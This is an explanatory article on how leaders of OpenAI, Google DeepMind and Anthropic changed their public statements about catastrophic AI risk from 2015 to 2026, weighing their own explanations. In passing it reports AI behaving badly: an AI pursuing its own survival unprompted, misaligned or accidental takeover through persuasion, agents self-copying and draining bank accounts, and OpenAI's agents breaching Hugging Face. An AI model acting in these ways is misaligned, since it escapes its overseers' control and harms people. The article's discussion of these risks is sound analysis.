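# Why AI company leaders changed how loudly they talk about catastrophic risk: their own explanations, tested

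## What did AI company leaders say about catastrophe from 2023 to 2026, and what changed?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes mass death, an irreversible loss of human control, or human extinction. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Since 2023, some of the best-known warnings have come from the heads of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

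The usual account is that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis moved towards talking about benefits and practical steps, Dario Amodei grew more outspoken, and all three backed a slower pace of development in September 2026. The leaders have given reasons for some of these changes, and critics have offered other, mostly less flattering explanations.

Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter) that makes the Claude models. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Now called Google DeepMind, it builds the Gemini models. Hassabis was its chief executive until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division* (2026)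 reports. He was therefore chair when he backed slower development that September. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit day to day as senior vice president rather than chief executive, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*.

### The starting point, 2015 to May 2023

Altman's public warnings go back at least to 2015, when he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015). He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to arrive but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a system pursuing almost any goal could use resources that people also use, and might wipe people out through indifference, as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. A program might also come to pursue its own survival, even if nobody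 had asked it to, because surviving would help with many goals.

He also wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. He warned that progress might look slow and then get out of control very quickly. He found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether the timing would be ten years or a hundred. He opened *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015) under the heading "The need for regulation" and complained that people had talked a lot about the danger and very little about what to do.

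*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories a week later, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stability AI chief executive Emad Mostaque.

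Altman and Hassabis were among the leading figures who did not sign the pause letter, according to Meyer (2023) in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer also lists Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, among those who did not sign, but does not say whether Dario Amodei did.

The letter quotes OpenAI as saying that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models. The signatories replied that this point had come. On paper, then, OpenAI and the letter's supporters both accepted that slowing down could be right, but they disagreed about when.

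All three men did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023. The signatories declare in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. Musk and Wozniak did not sign.

The statement contains no request for a pause, a law, or anything else that would bind a company. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, defended its brevity, saying that a longer text can bury the core message and that people might object to small details. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail was what attracted Altman and Daniela Amodei, who also signed, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do later. The signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei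 are good evidence that they would use the word "extinction" in public, but weak evidence of what they would give up to prevent it.

### The statements after that

Amodei has made much of his case in long essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he described what AI could do for a world that had dealt with the risks. He turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), published on 26 January according to Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he then worried that political institutions move too slowly for the technology. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for pacing, meaning deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. He announced a waiting period in a sequel, *We Must Pace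 the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November, which The Straits Times covered in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Altman's remarks are more scattered, and Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* collects several up to April 2026. In September he agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*), and Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Later that month Altman told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. In November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026)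 describes the plan.

The table also includes Hassabis's August announcement of his new role, in which he wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that matches human thinking.

| Date | Speaker | Occasion | What he said, in brief | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman | Blog post | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | Altman |
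| 30 May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Joint statement | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Center for AI Safety |
| 2024 | Amodei | Essay on benefits | AI could bring enormous advances in biology, the economy and peace | Amodei |
| 2025 | Altman | Podcast | Likens building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project: "what have we done?" | Platformer |
| 26 January 2026 | Amodei | Essay on dangers | "Humanity needs to wake up" | Platformer |
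| April 2026 | Altman | Blog post after an attack on his home | Fear of AI is "justified", but people should "de-escalate the rhetoric" | Platformer |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Essay on policy | Governments need authority to intervene when AI systems pose significant risks | Outlook India |
| 5 August 2026 | Hassabis | Announcement of his new role | AGI feels "close at hand"; he wants to "help influence what is to come" | ETV Bharat |
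| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | Essay on pacing | Without more safeguards, a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet in six months to a year | ABC7 |
| 12–13 September 2026 | Altman | Post on X | Pacing does not mean stopping, but development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" | ABC7 |
| September 2026 | Hassabis | Response to Amodei's essay | Supports the proposal | Alberto |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | Second essay on pacing | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones | The Straits Times |
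| 30 November 2026 | Altman, with Brockman | Company blog post | OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control | Constantin |

The leaders' requests changed much more than the severity of their statements. Altman wrote about the end of humanity in 2015 and about people losing control of their own future in November 2026. In May 2023 the three leaders asked for the risk to be a priority. In September 2026 they backed slower development, and by the end of November Amodei was asking for a waiting period and Altman wanted companies to prove they had enough safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Altman's proposal is still incomplete. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

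A dozen or so selected statements cannot show how often each man returned to the subject, which matters a lot for a claim that someone went quiet. The tone of some statements is also unclear. In his August announcement, Hassabis said AGI was close and that he looked forward to helping cure disease. He could have been calm about catastrophe, or he could just have been writing the way people usually do when they change jobs.

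### What it means to be louder

Loudness here means how often a leader raises catastrophic risk, how severe he says it is, how prominently he says it, and how much action he asks for. These can change separately. In April 2026, according to a criminal complaint, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Altman wrote that afternoon that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that society was going through its largest change in a long time, perhaps ever. In the same post he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but he did not say that the stakes had shrunk. A leader could similarly mention the danger less over several years while still considering it just as severe.

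A leader may sound very alarmed without talking about catastrophe, so the subject of a warning matters as well as its tone. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Altman in September 2026 on two ways in which AI progress "could go very badly". *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) lists them as losing control of alignment (the work of keeping AI systems to human intentions) and concentrating too much power. The first is a catastrophic risk. Too much power in a few human hands and mass job losses are serious dangers of another kind.

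A leader's belief about the risk, how much he emphasizes it in public, and the policy he asks for can change separately. An executive who spends a year talking about cures for cancer has changed his emphasis, but he may still think extinction just as likely as before. Between the pause letter and September 2026, Altman changed his position on policy, first objecting to one proposal for slowing down and later endorsing another. His belief may not have changed much, since OpenAI had already acknowledged in 2023 that a time for limits might come. His two public positions alone don't show whether he decided that time had arrived or came to think the technology more dangerous than he used to.

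### Who says why

A direct account is a leader's own explanation of why he now speaks differently, or why he spoke as he did before. In his September essay, for example, Amodei writes that "over the last few months" he has become convinced that investing in risk prevention is not enough and that companies must also slow down, and he explains what convinced him. A direct account may be false or incomplete, but others can check its claims, which in this case concern events in the middle of 2026.

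In an indirect account, a leader gives reasons for their present stance, and other people infer from those reasons why it changed. Altman's post on X of 30 November 2026 is mostly indirect. He argues that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (text reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). That is a reason to want limits, but it would have been as good a reason in 2023. He comes closer to a direct account when he admits that this is "not a natural position for me to be excited about", because he loves technological acceleration, but he does not say what led him to it.

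Many of the "shifts" in press coverage are journalists' interpretations, which the leader in question never confirmed. Platformer's headline credits Altman with "second thoughts", and its columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, finds a sudden call for calm hollow from a man who had sounded the alarm for a decade. But nothing he quotes from Altman's April post retracts the earlier warnings. In December, the headline of Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, attributed to Altman a statement that he does not make in any of the passages the article quotes. In those passages, Altman asks for limits and also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The headline has some basis, because Altman had asked in September for slower development, but it is an interpretation.

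Five explanations could account for the changes. The new-evidence explanation is that leaders speak differently because AI systems turned out more or less dangerous than they had thought. The adaptation explanation is that they speak more calmly because people and institutions have adjusted to AI better than expected. The framing explanation is that their beliefs are much the same, but they think a different way of speaking persuades better. The political explanation is that their words follow what governments, voters and critics reward or punish. The commercial explanation is that their words follow what helps their companies sell, recruit, raise money or hold back rivals.

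The leaders themselves offer the first three explanations. The political and commercial ones come mainly from other people. Alberto, for example, mentions a reading of Amodei's September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. More than one explanation can be true of the same leader, since sincere alarm can also be good for business. The adaptation explanation applies only to a leader who has grown calmer, so even if it explains the earlier years, it cannot account for September 2026.

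## How has Sam Altman explained his calmer tone?

Altman argued for gradual adjustment even when he sounded most alarmed. In February 2023, three months before he signed the extinction statement, he wrote on OpenAI's blog that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world". In the same post, which VentureBeat quotes, he expected powerful AI to greatly speed up progress and thought it better for people to adjust in small steps.

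Many of Altman's calmer remarks since then build on the idea of small steps, though some explain much more than others. His plainest admission that he had been wrong came in May 2026 and was about jobs.

### AGI as a non-event, 2024

In January 2024 Altman said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that when AGI arrived, the world would "freak out for two weeks" and people would then go back to doing human things. He called AGI a "surprisingly continuous thing" because OpenAI released a much better model every year. At a Bloomberg event shortly before, he had said AGI would change the world and jobs much less than everyone thinks.

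This explains his tone only indirectly. Altman gave a forecast and a reason for it, but did not mention having expected anything worse. VentureBeat made the comparison with 2023. It also pointed out that OpenAI's board had fired Altman two months earlier and rehired him within days, and that most of the directors, who had been focused on the dangers of AGI, had then left. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that these events changed his tone.

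The forecast is also hard to check, because Altman said in Davos that nobody agrees any more on what AGI means. He also left some room for doubt when the editor of The Economist asked what would happen if the board declared that OpenAI had reached AGI. He answered that "no one knows what happens next" and that the board would need time to sit down.

He went further at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024. The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* (2024) reports his guess that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". He added that many of the safety concerns "that we and others expressed" do not come "at the AGI moment". Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* reports him saying that the world would go on in mostly the same way with a faster economy, and that a "long continuation" would lead from AGI to superintelligence.

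This remark is partly a direct account, since Altman referred to concerns that he had expressed himself and revised their timing. Beebom called it a flip-flop, which is only half fair. His gravest warnings, in 2015 and February 2023, had been about machines more intelligent than people, and in December 2024 he still put the danger there. But OpenAI's 2023 post had also warned that AGI itself would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". He was now backing away from that warning, and the quoted remarks don't include anything he had learned in the meantime. (Some analysts suspected a bargaining move over OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.)

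The danger Altman described was still fairly close. Windows Central's *The safety concerns expressed actually don't come at the AGI moment* reports that he put superintelligence "a few thousand days away". Three thousand days is a little over eight years, so a listener could reasonably have expected serious trouble by the early 2030s.

### The argument from getting used to it, June 2025

Altman made the fullest case for calm in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he posted in June 2025. The singularity, a term the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularize with a 2005 book (Fortune, 2026), is the point at which technology passes human abilities and keeps accelerating. Altman claims that people will live through it without much of a jolt.

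Altman starts by observing that AI systems have become smarter than people in many ways, yet life is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He says people were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph, and very soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. They were also amazed that it could make a medical diagnosis, then became impatient for cures.

He generalizes from this that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve, and that each stretch will probably feel manageable to the people living through it. He asks readers to think back to 2020, when a prediction of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded wild, and to compare that with the five years that followed, which felt fairly ordinary.

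He also appeals to history, saying that whole classes of jobs will disappear but that people found new things to do after the industrial revolution. He adds that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake.

This evidence is all indirect, because Altman doesn't mention his 2015 blog post or the 2023 statement, or say that he has become calmer. Two readers with very different sympathies saw the essay as an attempt to persuade. The newsletter writer fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, considered it a serious piece that begins persuading with its title, which makes superintelligence sound manageable and even mundane. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing it but complained that he was trying to convince people everything would be fine when the default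 is that it won't be. Their readings fit the framing explanation but can't establish it, because a sincere optimist would also want to persuade.

Altman is less reassuring about catastrophe than his tone suggests. He opens by saying humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence". Six months earlier, he had said the safety concerns would come with superintelligence. He warns that a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people rely on the same system. He recommends solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

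In Altman's plan, society's ability to "learn and adapt quickly" comes in at the second stage, after somebody has solved alignment. On a strict reading, he offers adaptation as a way to cope with an aligned superintelligence, not as protection against one with the wrong goals.

### The fears he still described in 2025

Altman continued to talk about grave danger in the same year. He compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and said, "Maybe it's great, maybe it's bad". In September he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he hadn't had a good night's sleep since ChatGPT launched (Roytburg, 2025, *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched*). His lost sleep is weak evidence that he was worried about catastrophe in particular, because running a service that hundreds of millions of people use gives him plenty of other things to worry about.

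His conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen on 17 October 2025 is much more informative. In the transcript, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler), Altman says most people who think about AI safety fear either that a bad actor will use AI to do great harm or that a misaligned AI will take over on purpose. He thinks both groups neglect a "much scarier and more interesting" possibility, that AI models "accidentally take over the world".

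Altman imagines a world in which everybody talks to one model. As the model and its users learn from each other, it subtly convinces them of something, although nobody intended this and the model had no plan to do it. Cowen said that in his experience people are quite hard to persuade. "I hope you're right," Altman replied. He had already raised this worry in October 2023, when he posted that AI would probably be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman in general, and that this might lead to very strange outcomes.

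This scenario is in tension with his June essay, in which people's gradual adjustment to AI keeps the change manageable. In the accidental takeover, the harm happens through that same gradual adjustment, and there may never be a day on which anyone has reason to be alarmed.

He also told Cowen that most AI systems need no special oversight, but that an agent with a serious chance of copying itself across the internet and emptying bank accounts probably does. So within a few months of the essay, he was still describing severe risks, including two ways AI could escape human control. But he wasn't describing them prominently, since the accidental takeover came up near the end of a long conversation that had also covered lighter topics such as hotel bookings.

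### "De-escalate the rhetoric", April 2026

Altman wrote his April 2026 post within a day of the attack on his home. He included a family photograph, hoping it might deter the next person from throwing a Molotov cocktail. He wrote that "Words have power too" and mentioned an "incendiary article" published a few days earlier, a New Yorker profile by Ronan Farrow. Someone had told him that the article made things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI, and he had brushed the warning aside. These passages appear in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) cites a San Francisco Chronicle report that the suspect had recently written about fears that AI would lead to human extinction.

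Two publications disagreed about whose rhetoric Altman wanted to de-escalate. Mother Jones (2026) took the phrase "rhetoric and tactics" as aimed at critical journalism, while The Decoder took it as a call to the AI industry. The Decoder also quotes a passage in which he compares the companies' conflicts to a struggle over a "ring of power" and proposes sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring.

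According to a Fortune (2026) report on the attack, Altman called the fear justified and asked for "new policy" to help people through a difficult economic transition. He also predicted that progress would make the future "unbelievably good". He wanted a milder tone because he thought heated words could get people hurt. That reason concerns the effects of speech, not the size of the risk, so the post counts as an indirect account, and the framing explanation fits it best.

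Casey Newton, a Platformer columnist, objected that Altman had helped create the alarm he was now trying to calm. Newton argued that the heads of the AI companies had spent a decade describing their product in existential terms, and that the public had started to believe them. He cited a survey in which most voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful. If AI really may be the greatest threat to humanity's existence, he asked, shouldn't everyone expect people to freak out at some point, though without violence? A separate Fortune (2026) article reports that some pundits also blamed Altman's "sometimes apocalyptic rhetoric" for the climate around the attacks, though they meant his talk of AI displacing people. Other pundits blamed radical protesters or the press.

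Newton's objection is more convincing as a reply to anyone who thinks journalists invented the fear than as a charge of inconsistency. A person can believe that a danger is enormous and still want everyone to stop treating their opponents as villains, and Newton agrees with Altman that words have power and that anxiety must not turn into violence. Altman's request becomes hard to defend only if it also applies to frank statements of the risk, because it would then apply to his own from 2015. Newton also complains that OpenAI has fought the kind of democratic oversight Altman praises in the post, but that concerns the company's conduct more than Altman's tone.

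Altman answered a similar charge about six weeks later, at a conference in Sydney. He said people had been telling him that he could have saved the world "a lot of fear mongering". He replied that he had seen a real risk at the time and thought "we should probably talk about it", and that "it still may" happen. He was talking about jobs, but he could answer Newton the same way, by arguing that a danger that looks real is worth mentioning even if it causes some public anxiety, though this does not explain why the public should now speak more calmly about it.

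### The forecast he withdrew, May 2026

Altman gave his clearest direct account at the Sydney event on 26 May 2026, speaking by video link to Matt Comyn, the chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. He said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had, and that he was "delighted to be wrong about this". He no longer expected the sort of "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talk about, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026).

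This was a real change of position. In 2023 he told The Atlantic that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take*. On another occasion he said that entire categories of work would be "totally, totally gone". His new position also set him apart from Anthropic. In the same week, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

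Altman gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that the losses hadn't arrived. The second came from an experiment in which he let an AI answer his Slack messages and emails, with each reply labeled as coming from "Sam's AI", and then went back to writing some of the answers himself. He concluded that people care about dealing with other people, and that AI could not replace this "human part" of many jobs.

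Altman's earlier words offer some support for this account, because his expectations about his own communication did shift in the direction he described. In October 2025 he told Cowen that he expected his routine of emails, calls and Slack to change hugely, and he imagined people's AI agents working most things out between themselves. By May he could not imagine handing his personal communication over to an AI any time soon.

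One executive's inbox is weak evidence about the labour market, and Reuters notes that he cited no job numbers. He had already written in his June 2025 essay that people care about other people and not very much about machines, yet he still expected whole classes of jobs to disappear. So if he has described his reasoning accurately, the absence of those job losses must have been the main reason his view changed.

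But at the same event, Altman gave a different explanation for why those jobs had survived. He said companies had barely begun to use the technology and economic adoption was "still very early", according to Commonwealth Bank's *We try to think out loud* (2026). If so, the jobs may have survived because employers have been slow to adopt AI, and it would be too soon to say how well anyone has adapted.

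Outsiders suspected other motives. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, suggested that public opinion played a part. He said that Americans feel quite negative about AI, and that it was hard to tell whether the industry had changed its forecasts or was just trying to change the narrative (Schneid, 2026, *Sam Altman Says AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ He Once Predicted Probably Won’t Happen*). Gizmodo pointed to OpenAI's approaching stock market listing.

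Whatever Altman's motive, readers can infer little about catastrophe from his reversal on jobs, because he did not connect the two in the reported remarks. He thought OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. His old warnings about superhuman machines were mostly predictions about the technology, including what such systems would be able to do and what they would do to people who got in their way, so someone who trusts his assessment has no reason to discount them.

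The admission does support the case for calm in one way. Altman had been too pessimistic, and a society that handled the first years of AI better than he feared might handle the next ones better too. But his claim that society adapts quickly is also a prediction about social effects, the kind of prediction he says he gets wrong.

He also explained in Sydney why he speaks publicly about things he is unsure of. He said AI will affect so much of society that he would rather err towards "too much transparency and occasionally being wrong". He warned against the "psychologically convenient" pretence that the big changes are far off. By that standard, he ought to talk about catastrophe whenever he thinks it is a real possibility, even if he might later have to retract what he said.

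### Looking past superintelligence, summer 2026

In late July, after OpenAI's own agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman said he was finally thinking about what comes after superintelligence. Fortune reported that it was the first time in more than a decade that he had thought about "the next thing". The remark explains his calmer tone even less than the one in Davos, but it suggests that by then he more or less took the arrival of superintelligence for granted.

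The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*, a newsletter in circulation by mid-August, gives a paraphrased account of why he might distrust alarm. In this account, he accepts that some safety concerns are genuine but objects to people who use fear of AI to justify putting a small group in control of it and then ask everyone else to trust that group. He rejects this arrangement even in exchange for curing disease. He grew up on an internet without gatekeepers and wants AI to be just as open.

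This is another indirect account, and it follows his April remarks about the ring of power. It shifts the question from whether people can control AI to which people should. Altman's suspicion is a good reason to look hard at who is giving a warning, but a company that says "only we should have this" may be right about the danger even if it is also protecting its own interests.

### Does getting used to AI make a disaster less likely?

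Of these remarks, the ones in *The Gentle Singularity* come closest to the adaptation explanation. Most people did get used to chatbots, which is decent evidence that they can adapt to effects that are mild, frequent and easy to see. But it is very poor evidence about how they would handle a rare disaster, because they get no practice with one.

A few years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an irreversible AI disaster is 1 in 100 each year, three quiet years in a row are about 97% likely. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, they are about 99.7% likely. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should, after three quiet years, put the probability of the lower one at just under 51%, barely up from 50%. This calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, whereas Altman expects the systems to become far more capable, which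 makes the early years an even worse guide.

Altman made a better argument in February 2023, and it doesn't depend on how relaxed anyone feels. He said that if AI arrives in small steps, developers can find faults while the systems are still weak enough to fix, and governments have time to write rules.

He gave Cowen an example. OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT could encourage delusions in a very small share of people who were already close to a crisis when they asked it to play a role. In the summer of 2025 the company restricted the product heavily, which annoyed most of its users, then added protections and planned to loosen the rules again for adults. "This is one of these things that you learn as you go," he said. If his account is accurate, the steps worked roughly as they should from OpenAI's side, though people whose delusions deepened in the meantime may disagree.

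That kind of correction works only if someone notices the harm, people can undo it, and they do so before the next big advance. Altman has given reasons to doubt that these conditions will last. He has described an accidental takeover that nobody notices, and in 2015 he warned of a sudden loss of control. In the 2025 essay he sees a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" already under way, and considers what would happen if researchers could do a decade's work in a month, which is 120 times the normal speed. At that speed, engineers would have about three days to catch a mistake that they would now have a year to catch. Even if the curve still looked smooth on a graph, people would have very little time to learn from what happened.

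By May 2026 Altman was saying that the technology had already moved ahead of the companies trying to use it, and asking how anyone could run a business on quarterly plans when "the whole world is changing every month". The argument about correcting errors supports a calm tone only while change is slow enough for people to correct them. Once change is too fast for that, the same argument supports slowing down. Altman's backing for a slower pace in September 2026 was therefore at least consistent with what he had written in February 2023.

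## Did Demis Hassabis change his message, and what reasons has he given?

In October 2023, about five months after he signed the extinction statement, Hassabis told The Guardian that he was not in the "pessimistic" camp on AI. In the same interview, he asked governments to take the risk as seriously as climate change and suggested starting with an international body like the United Nations' climate panel. So he was already combining optimism with warnings at a time when he is usually described as alarmed. If he later moved towards benefits, he must have changed how much he emphasised each, which is harder to show than a reversal like Altman's on jobs.

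He sounded much the same in 2025. At an AI summit in Paris that February, he warned that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, as Axios (2025) reported. He also said that rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, and he pointed to climate change as an example of how hard such agreement is to reach.

In a video interview that Wired (2025) released in June, Hassabis spoke of new cures and energy sources, and also of the worry that the first AI systems might have the wrong values or be unsafe, which "could be also very bad". The interviewer said that AI companies used to say "please regulate us" and had since stopped. Hassabis replied that smart regulation still made sense. He said it would have to be nimble, because researchers keep learning more about the technology, and international, which he thought was the bigger problem.

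Hassabis said he still wanted regulation but did not say why the companies had stopped asking for it, so the exchange gives little support to any of the five explanations. It is better evidence that his own position didn't change, since a year later he asked for regulation in nearly the same words. He may have raised the danger less often in those years, but a handful of interviews is too few to tell.

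### Why he talks about benefits and solutions

Hassabis gave most of his reasons in a May 2026 conversation with Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University (transcript in McDowell, 2026). When Levin brought up Americans' negative view of AI, Hassabis said the public was right to be concerned, but he also faulted some of his peers for being "way too certain" in their pronouncements. He suspected that the public was noticing ulterior motives behind some of the messaging, such as raising money. This is the commercial explanation, though he was applying it to his peers.

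Hassabis bases his approach on uncertainty. He told Levin that the science isn't settled and that leading scientists wouldn't agree even on a short list of safety checks. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he concludes that "cautious optimism" is the right strategy when the stakes are high and nobody knows what will happen. This explains any change in his message only indirectly, since he doesn't say that he used to be more certain.

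Hassabis's uncertainty justifies his caution much better than his optimism, because not knowing whether AI is safe is a good reason to test it but no reason to expect good results. His optimism comes mainly from a belief that people have always solved their problems under pressure. But that record is bound to look good, because nobody would be left to report a failure that killed everyone. He also isn't always so uncertain, since in the same conversation he was "sure" that AI would help with climate, energy and disease.

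His second reason is what AI has already done for science. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. DeepMind released about 200 million predicted structures for free, and by his count three million researchers in 190 countries use the system. He told Levin that there should be 20 AlphaFolds, and that the industry should stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and actually cure it.

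He said this in answer to the question about hostile public opinion, so he partly wants benefits to change people's minds. That fits the framing explanation, though he wants to persuade people with results, not just a gentler tone.

AlphaFold's record is evidence that AI can do a lot of good, but AlphaFold is a specialized tool, so we can learn very little from its success about whether people could control a general system that acts on its own. Hassabis makes this distinction himself. He said that with a magic wand he would have built AGI slowly in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the best minds checking each other's work. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but scientists could have used parts of the research for specialized tools in the meantime, so society would not have had to wait for the benefits. AlphaFold's record therefore supports the slow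 route he says he wanted more than the fast one the industry took.

The third reason is competition. Levin asked Hassabis whether the companies should still regulate themselves, and how his view of the situation compared with what he used to say. Hassabis said that chatbots had changed everything. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots, learned language from the internet far better than he had expected, and he called this probably the only scientific surprise of the previous 15 years. AI then became a product that companies could improve with money and engineering, which he said led to perhaps the most ferocious competition ever. A geopolitical race between the United States and China added to it.

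Hassabis described the result as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that spends longer on safety falls behind one that doesn't, even though all of them would be better off if everyone took care. He concluded that companies could not fix this alone and that governments had to be involved somehow.

This answer is the nearest he comes to directly explaining a change in policy, since Levin had asked him to compare his views then and now. It explains why he no longer trusts voluntary restraint, although he already wanted international oversight in 2023. It doesn't explain why he would talk more about benefits. His worry about the race also wasn't new, since he had already warned about it in Paris and told Levin that it had troubled him for 10 or 15 years.

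Hassabis gave another reason in October 2026, in a magazine profile published in Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He said the future was "not all disaster, and it's not all nirvana", and that he was "very much in the solutions business". According to the profile, he thinks it irresponsible to raise problems without trying to solve them. This too is an indirect account, but it matches what he has done fairly well, since his longest warning of 2026 was also a detailed proposal.

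His colleague Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, also signed the 2023 statement. Three years later, she used the same word for a different failing, saying it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). She put the probability at "not zero" and said anything more precise would be a guess. She also recalled that when the internet and social media arrived, businesses had talked too little about what could go wrong.

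Hassabis and Ibrahim don't contradict each other, since a person can talk about extinction and also work to prevent it. She is blunter about the danger and more doubtful than he is that an age of plenty is coming. Her account is decent evidence that a senior person at DeepMind still stood by the statement in August 2026 and felt free to say so. It is nearly useless for estimating the risk, because "not zero" could mean one in a million or one in three.

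### How he became louder in 2026

In May 2026, Hassabis closed Google I/O, the company's developer conference, by saying that people were standing in "the foothills of the singularity". Altman had used the word a year earlier to reassure people. Hassabis uses it for the period around the arrival of AGI, which he told Levin would in effect be a new human era.

Hassabis himself gave three explanations for the remark within about a week. He told Semafor that the closing line had been debated "back and forth" and that he wanted to be "authentic" about what he was thinking. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said he had used "a little bit provocative" terms because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare more urgently. He told Levin that several developments had arrived sooner than he expected, that AI agents had become really useful that year, and that society did not have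 long to get ready.

These explanations are reasonably consistent. Hassabis says that new evidence changed his view of the timing, and that he then chose a striking word to get other people to act on it. He was more open about choosing words for effect than Altman was in *The Gentle Singularity*. But his remark was about how soon the change would come and how large it would be. It was not by itself a warning of catastrophe, and a listener at a product launch could easily have taken it as a boast.

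The July essay was much clearer. Hassabis wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away, that frontier models already posed challenges for cybersecurity, and that nuclear and biological threats might soon follow. He added that people would eventually need strong safeguards to keep control of AI systems that act on their own and improve themselves. He was confident that people could deal with the technical risks if they gave themselves enough time, but he wrote that "we aren't doing that".

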